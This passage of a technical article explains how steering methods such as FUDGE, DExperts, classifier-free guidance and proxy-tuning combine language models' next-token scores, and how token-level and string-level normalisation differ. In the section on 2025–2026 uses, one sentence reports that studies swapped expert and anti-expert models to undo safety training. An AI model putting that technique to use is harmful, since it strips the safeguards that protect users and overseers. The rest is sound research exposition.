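# Steering text by combining language models' scores, and the gap between scoring tokens and scoring strings

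## Language models as probability distributions over tokens and strings

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Chatbots, coding assistants and translation systems produce their output by sampling from those probabilities, one small piece of text at a time. Whoever runs the model can inspect the probabilities before each draw and change them by adding a second model's scores, subtracting a third's, or forbidding some continuations. This steers the output without retraining, typically toward a particular style, less toxic language, or a format that another program can read.

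The adjustment happens piece by piece, though, while readers care about the finished text. Whether that matters turns on some fairly elementary probability.

### Tokens and their scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a tokeniser splits text into them before the model processes it. Most current open models use some form of byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which *ab* is the most common pair in a text and becomes a new symbol, *d*. The most common pair is then *dc*, which becomes *e*, so *e* stands for *abc*. After enough merges on English text, common words are single tokens and rare ones remain split into pieces.

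The number of rounds is a design choice. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of about 50,000 for GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), 128,000 for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The trend is upward, but *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists only 32,768 for Mistral Large 2.

A language model receives each token as a number. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with GPT-2's tokeniser and the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The comma becomes 11, "kingdom" becomes 13239, and each "the", with its preceding space, becomes 262. GPT-2 then gives " one" a probability of 0.98 as the next token, and choosing the most likely token at each step completes the proverb with "one-eyed man is king".

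That 0.98 belongs to a next-token distribution, a list of probabilities with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The model first computes a raw score for each token, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(s_v)}{\sum_u \exp(s_u)}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $s_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum in the denominator, the normalising constant, runs over the whole vocabulary. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because a constant added to every logit cancels. A logit is therefore a log-probability, up to a constant that all tokens share at that step. Adding two models' logits thus multiplies their probabilities, up to a constant factor, and many methods for combining models rely on this.

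Two common adjustments need only one model. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau = 0.5$, the probability of the most likely of the three tokens above rises from 0.67 to 0.87. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales the rest.

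### From tokens to strings

To write a text, the program draws a token, appends it, computes the next distribution and draws again, until it draws a special end-of-string token. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of the whole string as the product of the steps:

$$p(y) = p(\text{end} \mid y)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the two-word string "The best" has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. The last factor is the probability that the string ends after "best".

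The stopping factor is easy to overlook, and without it a short string and its longer continuations could not be separate outcomes. Take an invented model that answers an offer and knows only five replies:

```
start
├── Yes  0.5
│    ├── (end)   0.4    "Yes"          0.20
│    └── please  0.6    "Yes please"   0.30
└── No   0.5
     ├── (end)   0.3    "No"           0.15
     ├── thanks  0.5    "No thanks"    0.25
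     └── way     0.2    "No way"       0.10
```

The reply always ends after "please", "thanks" or "way". Each number on the right is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the five numbers add up to 1.

In this tree, "No" has probability 0.15 as a complete reply and 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.50 as the beginning of a reply. The second figure is the prefix probability of "No", the total probability of all strings that begin with it. Next-token probabilities are ratios of prefix probabilities, so "Thanks" follows "No" with probability 0.25/0.50 = 0.5, and the reply stops at "No" with probability 0.15/0.50 = 0.3.

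One can therefore start from the strings and recover the steps. For "No thanks" the ratios are 0.50/1, then 0.25/0.50, then 0.25/0.25, and when they multiply, everything in the middle cancels and leaves 0.25. Cotterell and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that every probability distribution over strings has an exact equivalent in next-token distributions. The converse needs a small caveat. Next-token distributions that give too little probability to stopping can lose some of the total to sequences that never end, and in one of their examples the finite strings add up to only a third. A cap on length, which most users impose anyway, removes the problem. (More than one token sequence can usually spell the same string, and its probability is then the sum over all of them. The toy model leaves that out.)

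### Local and global normalisation

When a model is used on its own, sampling token by token needs no correction, because the model's next-token distributions are the ones its string distribution implies. Sampling this way produces "Yes please" 30% of the time, which is that string's probability under the model. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, note that this procedure is mathematically equivalent to drawing a complete string at once.

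Edited probabilities no longer add up to one, and there is more than one way to fix this. Suppose the toy model uses top-k sampling with $k = 2$. The first step has only two options, so it doesn't change. After "No" there are three, and top-k sampling removes the least likely, "way". The four remaining replies have a total probability of 0.90.

Local normalisation rescales the scores at each step so that they sum to 1. After "No", the scores 0.3 and 0.5 add up to 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 turns them into 0.375 and 0.625. Global normalisation multiplies the unnormalised step scores along each path, then divides each complete string's score by 0.90, the total for all complete strings.

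| Reply | Original model | Top-2, local | Top-2, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Yes please | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| No | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| No thanks | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| No way | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The global version keeps the original proportions, so "Yes please" is still 1.2 times as likely as "No thanks". The local version puts "No thanks" ahead. It still starts half of all replies with "No", so the 0.10 removed from that branch, a fifth of its probability, all goes to the branch's two remaining replies. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a four-symbol model with the same kind of reversal, where *ab* is more probable than *ba* until locally normalised top-2 sampling swaps their order.

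Temperature has a similar effect. At $\tau = 0.5$, applied step by step, the toy model still opens with "Yes" half the time. Squaring the probabilities of the five complete replies and rescaling once would raise that to 58%, because the probability of "Yes" is split between two fairly likely replies while that of "No" is spread over three, and squaring shrinks a total more when it is more spread out. Karan and Du (2025) make the general point in *Reasoning with Sampling* that sharpening whole strings favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations, while low temperature favours tokens that lead to many less likely ones.

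Local normalisation is nonetheless standard practice because it is feasible. Its sum has one term per vocabulary item, whereas the global sum has one term per string. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows about 16 billion two-token sequences. With no limit on length, the global sum has infinitely many terms, and Cotterell and colleagues point out that no general-purpose algorithm computes such a sum.

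A program could also sample from the global column of the table token by token, because any distribution over strings has its own next-token distributions. Step-by-step generation is therefore not itself at fault. The program would open with "No" with probability 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44, instead of 0.5. Finding that 0.44 at the first step is hard because it depends on how the edit affects every possible continuation.

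### Combining two distributions

With two models, or one model under two prompts, the basic operations are multiplying and averaging. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that suit both. Suppose, with made-up figures, that only three next tokens are possible:

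| Next token | Physicist prompt | Author prompt | Product | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Sagan | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Baldwin | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The product multiplies the two probabilities in each row (0.06, 0.09, 0.06) and divides by their total, 0.21. The mixture takes a weighted average, here with equal weights, and needs no rescaling. Sagan ranks first under the product and last under the mixture. The product favors tokens that both prompts make likely, and it gives zero probability to any token that either prompt gives zero. In the mixture, a token that only one prompt makes likely keeps a good share of its probability.

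Mixtures and products can both be weighted. In a mixture, the weights are shares that add up to one. In a product, they are exponents on the probabilities, or equivalently multipliers on the logits, and they can be negative. "Subtracting" a model means giving it a negative exponent, which divides by its probabilities.

The usual measure of how far a distribution $q$ lies from a distribution $p$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over outcomes drawn from $q$ of the logarithm of $q$'s probability divided by $p$'s:

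$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence between $q$ and $p$ is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. As Chan and colleagues explain, the weighted product (with positive exponents that add up to one) is the distribution with the smallest weighted total divergence from itself to the models, while the mixture has the smallest total from the models to itself. The first total is large when the distribution puts probability where some model has almost none, and the second is large when it leaves out something that some model makes likely.

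### Which distribution results

In the definition of a product, $x$ can be either a next token or a complete string. For next tokens, the program multiplies the models' scores and rescales at every step. When $x$ is a complete string, each model scores the whole string, and the product of their scores is rescaled once. These are again local and global normalisation, now with two models instead of one edited model, and the results can differ in the same way.

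Chan and colleagues found that, with their two prompts, the step-by-step product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." compared with the product over whole strings. An opening like "a" is a likely next token after both prompts, so the step-by-step product gives it a high probability before the rest of the reply determines whether it suits either prompt.

So when somebody combines models step by step, which distribution over strings results, and is it the one they wanted?

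Much of current practice implies that the gap between scoring tokens and scoring strings is not an urgent problem, because combining next-token scores takes little compute and steers text in the intended direction, and the output is what counts. Welleck and colleagues catalogue several methods that work this way. Chan and colleagues argue instead that language models are distributions over strings, so a proper combination has to score whole strings, approximately if exact calculation is out of reach. A third position is that tokens are the wrong unit, since people read and write characters. Vieira and colleagues provide the main tool for this approach, a method for converting a model over tokens into a model over characters.

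## The case for combining next-token scores

The usual way to change how a language model writes is to train it further. This requires access to the model's weights, examples of the wanted behaviour and, for a large model, a lot of hardware. Each new target requires another round of training. Combining next-token scores avoids most of this. It requires the model's scores at each step, a second source of scores and some arithmetic. A single number sets the strength of the adjustment, and a user can change it between requests. Someone using a model only through a company's API can't access its weights, but can still combine scores if the API returns them.

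The extra scores can come from a classifier, other language models, or the same model under a different prompt. Classifiers are the best place to start because steering token by token with a perfect classifier gives exactly the right distribution over strings.

### Bayes' rule and FUDGE

Take a translation model that writes informal English, and a user who wants formal English. Formality is an attribute of the finished text, and Bayes' rule turns it into a rule for the next token. With $a$ for the attribute:

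$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\;P(a \mid y_{<t}, y_t)}{P(a \mid y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the model's ordinary next-token probability times the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if it continues with this token. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program can ignore it and rescale the numerators to sum to 1.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses small classifiers to estimate the probability of the attribute. To train them, Yang and Klein cut labelled texts at every position and gave each fragment the label of the complete text. A classifier therefore learns to predict whether the complete text will have the attribute, not whether the fragment already does. During generation, it scores the language model's 200 most likely tokens. The program adds each token's log-probabilities from the classifier and the language model,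 then picks a token based on the sums.

The look-ahead is visible in FUDGE's output. In text about space, it introduced "a mysterious ship". The word "ship" was not on the list of space words that defined the topic, but it led easily to "Earth", which was on the list.

Yang and Klein also gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. It never succeeded unaided. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. The steered lines were less fluent as measured by perplexity, the usual automatic measure, which rose from 44 to 71. Perplexity is higher when a separate language model assigns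 the text a lower probability.

FUDGE's look-ahead matters a good deal in practice. On topic control, human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, against 16% for the unsteered model, and rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent. A cruder method without look-ahead, which added a fixed bonus to the listed words, often repeated them, and raters gave it 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, against 4.2 for FUDGE.

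### When steering by tokens is exact

Multiplying the Bayes formula over all the steps of a text, including the end-of-string token, makes each denominator cancel against the classifier term from the step before:

$$\prod_t P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,\frac{P(a \mid y_{\le t})}{P(a \mid y_{<t})} \;=\; P(y)\,\frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

The right-hand side is Bayes' rule for the whole string, so with a perfect classifier, sampling one token at a time produces each string exactly as often as it should occur among texts with the attribute.

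The toy model with five replies illustrates this. Suppose only "Yes please" (probability 0.30) and "No thanks" (0.25) count as polite. Among polite replies, "Yes please" should then appear 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, of the time. A perfect classifier outputs 0.6 after "Yes", because 60% of replies that begin that way continue with "please", and 0.5 after "No". Multiplying each output by the model's probability for that first token gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "No", which rescale to 0.55 and 0.45. At the second token, impolite continuations score 0, so only polite replies can be generated.

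| Reply | Whole-string target | Perfect classifier, strength 1 | Perfect classifier, strength 2 | Strength 1, but 0.8 after "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes please | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| No thanks | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Strength 2 means squaring the classifier's output. For whole strings this should change nothing, because a finished reply is either polite or not, and squaring leaves 1 and 0 as they are. For fragments, squaring turns 0.6 and 0.5 into 0.36 and 0.25, which pushes the first token toward "Yes". Since every reply was already polite, the extra strength only makes the model agree more often.

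The classifier in the last column scores finished replies correctly but scores "Yes" too high. This also distorts the result, and no later step corrects it.

Both failures break the same condition. Local normalisation is harmless as long as the classifier's output $b$ for a text equals the average of its outputs one token later, weighted by the language model's probabilities:

$$b(y_{<t}) = \sum_v P(v \mid y_{<t})\;b(y_{<t}, v)$$

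The sum on the right is the constant that local normalisation divides by, so everything cancels as before when this condition holds. Squaring breaks the condition because the square of an average is generally not the average of the squares. After "Yes", the squared output is 0.36, while the average of the squared outputs one token later is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Yang and Klein recognised the problem with strength. They write that multiplying the classifier's scores by a constant would be trivial but "deviates from our Bayesian factorization", and they leave the constant out. Their topic experiment is arguably an exception. They gave each word's classifier an exponent of $4/N$ because a text needs only a few of the $N$ listed words to be on topic. They also say that FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the attribute, because the classifier only approximates the true probability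 and considers only 200 tokens.

The condition averages over text that the language model itself would write, so the choice of training data matters. For the couplets, the classifiers were trained on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, which is the kind of text the condition requires. For formal translation, the classifier was trained on a separate collection of English sentences about entertainment and music, so there is no particular reason to expect its outputs to average correctly. It still raised average formality from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 17.0 to 18.0, without any fine-tuning of the translation model.

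### GeDi: language models as classifiers

An ordinary classifier has to process every candidate token separately, which is why FUDGE stops at 200. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a cheaper way. They used a class-conditional language model, which writes a particular kind of text when a label comes first, and ran it once with the wanted label $c$ and once with the opposite label $\bar c$. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives:

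$$P(c \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{P(y_{\le t} \mid c)}{P(y_{\le t} \mid c) + P(y_{\le t} \mid \bar c)}$$

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so two runs are enough to classify the whole vocabulary. When a 345-million-parameter model guided the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without guidance. PPLM, an older method that uses a classifier's gradients to adjust the large model's internal state, took 3.1 seconds per token.

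Comparing two labels also cancels what they have in common. A model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" likely under both the positive and the negative label, so the comparison barely raises the word's score, and the guidance also works on text unrelated to films.

In GeDi, Krause and colleagues deliberately departed from the exact case. They raised the classifier's probability to a power above 1, divided log-probabilities by the length of the text, and filtered out tokens that the classifier rated poorly. They describe these steps as heuristics that worked well in practice but were "not necessarily optimal".

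### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier and added the scores of language models directly. Their method uses a base model, an "expert" fine-tuned on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on text without it. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the three models' logits for a token $v$, the combined distribution is:

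$$\tilde P(v \mid y_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_v + \lambda\,(z^+_v - z^-_v)\big) \;\propto\; P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength, which other papers write as α, γ or ω. A token's score rises if the expert assigns it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, falls if the expert assigns it a lower one, and stays the same if the two probabilities are equal.

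Here is one step with invented numbers. The text so far is "That argument is", the vocabulary has four tokens, and the experts were trained on polite and abusive comments.

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Result, λ = 1 | Result, λ = 2 | λ = 2, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| stupid | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
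| unclear | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| purple | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0 |

For "stupid" at $\lambda = 1$, the score is 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing by the sum of the four scores, 1.52, gives a probability of about 0.05. At $\lambda = 2$ the ratio is squared, so the score drops to 0.40 × 0.2² = 0.016 and the token's probability is close to zero.

Neither expert makes "purple" likely, but one gives it five times the probability the other does (0.05 against 0.01), so at $\lambda = 2$ its probability rises from 0.02 to 0.13. Ratios between two small probabilities are often noise, so combining scores this way can promote tokens it shouldn't. DExperts therefore keeps only the base model's most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability (90% in the experiments), before applying the experts. This removes "purple" in the example, so the experts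 can't raise its probability.

The main experiment, from 2021, used GPT-2 Large as the base model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes on human-labelled comments, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens at $\lambda = 2$ and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. The middle column below is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

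| Method | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large trained further on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 |

The expert alone hardly helped, so most of the benefit comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned models. Small experts reduced toxicity as much as large ones did, but the resulting text was somewhat less fluent. Toxicity classifiers are unreliable and overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities, so the team also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. Raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points, and found the two equally fluent. The difference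 measured by the classifier was much larger, but that figure counts the worst of 25 continuations, while raters compared single ones.

Other results support the practical case more directly. Training experts on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text took around three minutes on one graphics processor, and the resulting experts reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. The method also worked on GPT-3 Ada, where it reduced the toxic share from 0.515 to 0.111 even though OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step.

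Liu and colleagues steered sentiment in the same way. On prompts that GPT-2 continued positively half the time, the share of positive continuations rose to 94%. On prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the share rose to 36%. Perplexity rose from 29 to 46. Varying $\lambda$ traded sentiment against fluency smoothly, which is useful for anyone who wants to adjust the steering gradually.

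### PREADD and classifier-free guidance: one model under two prompts

A prompt can take the place of a fine-tuned expert. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, ran one model twice at each step, with and without an extra instruction $r$ in front of the text, and scaled the difference:

$$\log P(v \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda\,\big[\log P(v \mid r, y_{<t}) - \log P(v \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the instruction has no effect, and at $\lambda = 1$ the result is ordinary prompting. Larger values exaggerate the instruction's effect, and negative values steer the text away from it.

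Negative values of $\lambda$ are useful because telling a model not to do something can fail, at least with models not trained to follow instructions. Pei and colleagues gave OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, the 1,000 most toxic prompts in a standard collection. Its continuations had an average toxicity of 0.375. Adding an instruction to avoid toxic text raised this to 0.441. Using an instruction for toxic text at $\lambda = -1$ lowered it to 0.299, while FUDGE lowered it to 0.355. Human raters called 44% of the steered continuations toxic, against 56% of the originals.

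Setting $\lambda = 2$ reversed the sentiment of positive film reviews 63% of the time, while ordinary prompting succeeded 31% of the time. But when the absolute value of $\lambda$ exceeded about 2.5, the text tended to degenerate, because the adjustment could greatly increase the scores of nonsensical tokens. The score of "purple" in the worked example rises for much the same reason.

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, arrived at the same formula from image generation. Image models often ignore part of a prompt, and classifier-free guidance makes them follow it more closely by exaggerating the difference that the prompt makes. The derivation again uses Bayes' rule. To favor texts $y$ that fit a prompt $c$, one can weight the unprompted model by $P(c \mid y)^\lambda$. Since $P(c \mid y)$ is proportional to $P(y \mid c)/P(y)$, no separate classifier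 is necessary:

$$P(y)\,P(c \mid y)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid c)^{\lambda}}{P(y)^{\lambda - 1}}$$

Sanchez and colleagues tested $\lambda = 1.5$ on standard benchmarks with three families of models. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3%, above the 77.9% scored by Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. But every model they tested got worse on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and the LLaMA models also got worse at trivia questions. Guidance nearly doubles the computation because it runs the model twice, and they argue that it improves results about as much as doubling the model's size would. When models reasoned step by step through arithmetic problems, mild guidance produced more answers in a valid format and raised accuracy, while strong guidance kept answers in a valid format but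 lowered accuracy.

### Proxy-tuning: transferring the effect of fine-tuning

The DExperts formula doesn't require the experts to represent an attribute like politeness. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used it to imitate fine-tuning as a whole. They took a small model before and after fine-tuning and added the difference in logits to a large model that had never had the fine-tuning:

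$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

The main test used Meta's Llama 2, which has base and chat versions at several sizes. The 7-billion-parameter pair steered the 70-billion-parameter base model, and the 70-billion-parameter chat model served as the comparison for direct training. All figures are percentages.

| Test | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | 7B chat |
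|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Arithmetic word problems (correct) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at this size, and 91.1% at 13 billion parameters. These averages probably overstate how well the method works. Proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap in arithmetic, but it scored higher than the chat model on open-ended misleading questions, which raises the average. The base model also starts from a very low score because it rarely responds to a question with an answer. The last column is a fairer baseline for someone who already has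 the 7B chat model. Compared with that baseline, the large model adds 9 points in arithmetic and between 3 and 6 on the other tests where there was room to improve.

For code, the large model added very little. The 70B base model, steered by a 7B model trained on Python, solved 70.7% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 68.9% for the 7B model alone. On another benchmark, the steered model solved 50.6% and the 7B model alone solved 53.6%.

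Training an expert on a single task gave better results. With a 7B expert fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, proxy-tuning raised the 70B model's accuracy from 9.6% to 53.9%, above the expert's own 40.6%. The fine-tuning data marked each final answer with four hash symbols, and more than 99.7% of the steered model's answers did the same, so the method can promote tokens that the large model would almost never have chosen.

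Liu and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, whose interface returned only five log-probabilities per step and didn't let users continue a partial answer. That restricted them to multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer. An expert trained on news articles about the questions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%, even though the expert alone scored only 37.2%.

Liu, who was first author on the DExperts and proxy-tuning papers, measured proxy-tuning's running time in a dissertation, *Between Language and Models* (2026). Running the three models one after another took about 2.4 times as long as running a tuned model at 13B and 1.5 times as long at 70B. Running them in parallel on three graphics processors removed most of the delay. Proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the test, most often near the start of an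 answer.

The dissertation also compares proxy-tuning with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small number of added weights and requires full access to the model. At 70B, LoRA did better on both trivia (75.3% against 62.7%) and arithmetic (63.0% against 53.9%), but training took about 15 times as long as fine-tuning the 7B expert. At 13B, proxy-tuning did better on arithmetic (43.9% against 32.4%). So a user with full access and enough hardware would often do better to train the large model, and the case for proxy-tuning is strongest when the user lacks one of these.

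### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In finance, researchers often test a forecasting method on past data, and a language model that has read about what happened next will look better than it is. Training a large model only on text from before a given date would solve this, at enormous cost. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, instead subtract the unwanted knowledge during generation, which they call divergence decoding. They fine-tune one small model on information to forget and another on information to retain, and adjust the large model's logits:

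$$\ell_{\text{large}} + \lambda\,(\ell_{\text{retain}} - \ell_{\text{forget}})$$

A second version forbids the $k$ tokens whose scores differ most in favor of the "forget" model and leaves the rest alone.

Merchant and Levy tested this with Google's Gemma 3, using the 27-billion-parameter model as the base and 4-billion-parameter models for the adjustment. They collected company mergers that the large model had memorised, split them into two halves, and targeted one at a time. When asked to suggest a company for acquisition, the adjusted model named the targeted deals significantly less often, and its score on a general benchmark barely fell. In another test, they trained the "forget" model on reports from 2014 to 2016 and the "retain" model on reports from 2022 to 2024, then asked the adjusted model to pick airline stocks. The adjustment reduced the influence of the airlines' older reputations.

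At these sizes, the two small models add about 30% to the computation per token. On a separate benchmark built from news articles, even simple models that count three-word sequences worked, and they added almost no computation. But the method is sensitive to format. If the large model begins a list with "1." and a small model gives a different layout higher probability, the difference between the small models' scores at that step can be mostly noise.

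*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) describes transferring reasoning from a small model to a large one. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains of reasoning guides Qwen2.5-32B, a model 21 times its size without that training. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, the larger model's scores rose by 21.5% in relative terms. Training the small model specifically to correct the large one's errors raised the gain to 24.2%.

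Safety is another common use. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) lists DExperts and proxy-tuning among the forerunners of current work on inference-time alignment, which steers a model toward acceptable behaviour without changing its weights. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) tests a variant that consults an aligned model only when the probability of the base model's top token falls below a set threshold. Performance improved for some pairs of models and tasks and fell for others. Liu's dissertation cites studies that used the same arithmetic to undo a model's safety training by swapping the expert and anti-expert.

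Most of these methods need models that share a vocabulary, because they add scores token by token. Recent work is lifting that restriction. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) proxy-tunes Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of small models that use a different tokeniser, and the tuned model outperforms both the base model and the small expert. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) combines scores from models with different vocabularies to restore refusals of harmful requests, and it outperformed proxy-tuning on five of six benchmarks even where the vocabularies matched.

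### What the methods claim about whole strings

Of these methods, only FUDGE has a full argument connecting its next-token scores to a distribution over strings, and that argument holds at strength 1 with a perfect classifier. DExperts and PREADD define their combinations for the next token only. They evaluate the finished text with classifiers, perplexity and human raters, but don't state which distribution over strings their procedures sample from.

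Sanchez and colleagues do make a claim about strings. They write the product of their adjusted next-token probabilities as proportional to $P(y \mid c)^\lambda / P(y)^{\lambda-1}$ for the complete text. This omits the constants that local normalisation introduces. With $s_t$ for the unnormalised score at step $t$ and $Z_t$ for that step's normalising constant, the procedure gives a string the probability

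$$\prod_t \frac{s_t}{Z_t}, \qquad\text{whereas the formula for complete texts gives}\qquad \frac{1}{Z}\prod_t s_t.$$

Each $Z_t$ depends on the text so far, so different strings generally have different divisors. At $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, every $Z_t$ equals 1 and the two expressions agree, but the combination is then just the unprompted or the prompted model, respectively. The benchmark tests use $\lambda = 1.5$, where the derivation does not guarantee that the two expressions are equal.

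Some of the experimental evidence doesn't depend on these constants. In the instruction-following tests of proxy-tuning, for example, the program always took the highest-scoring token, and dividing all the scores at one step by the same number can't change which is highest. (It doesn't follow that the resulting string has the highest score overall.)

Proxy-tuning also has a defence that the other methods lack, because its target is an actual model, the large one after direct fine-tuning. If fine-tuning would shift the large model's logits at every step exactly as it shifted the small model's, the token-level combination would reproduce the tuned large model's next-token distributions, and therefore its distribution over strings. Multiplying the three models' probabilities for complete strings would then generally give the wrong distribution, because it leaves out the $Z_t$.

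Merchant and Levy state a version of this condition for divergence decoding, which is that if the wanted model and the available one differ linearly in their logits, some choice of small models and strength recovers the wanted model perfectly. They offer the second version of their method, which forbids tokens, for cases where the condition fails. How closely real models satisfy the condition is an open question. Llama 2 scored 32.0% on arithmetic with proxy-tuning and 51.8% with direct training, which suggests that the shift from a small model can be a rough substitute for the real one.

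## Model arithmetic as an optimisation over next-token distributions

DExperts and PREADD work reasonably well by adding and subtracting log-probabilities, but neither starts from a stated goal that justifies doing so. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023), Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues state such a goal as an optimisation problem, solve it for the next-token distribution, and recover most of the earlier methods as special cases. They presented the work as a spotlight poster at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and revised the paper in 2026.

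The practical result is a notation in which a user writes a formula such as $M - 0.6\,M_{\text{toxic}}$ and a program samples from the combination. Here $M$ is a language model and $M_{\text{toxic}}$ is the same model with a toxic instruction in front of the text. The coefficients in these formulas don't mean quite what they seem to.

### The problem and its solution

Take several next-token distributions $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ for the same text so far. The goal is a single distribution $P$ that stays close to some of them and, if the user wants, far from others. Dekoninck and colleagues measure distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and give each input a weight $f_i(x)$, which can differ from token to token:

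$$\min_P \;\sum_{i}\sum_x P(x)\,f_i(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

A positive weight pulls $P$ toward an input and a negative weight pushes it away. Suppose that the weights add up to the same positive number $F$ for every token. The solution is then the softmax of the weighted average of the log-probabilities:

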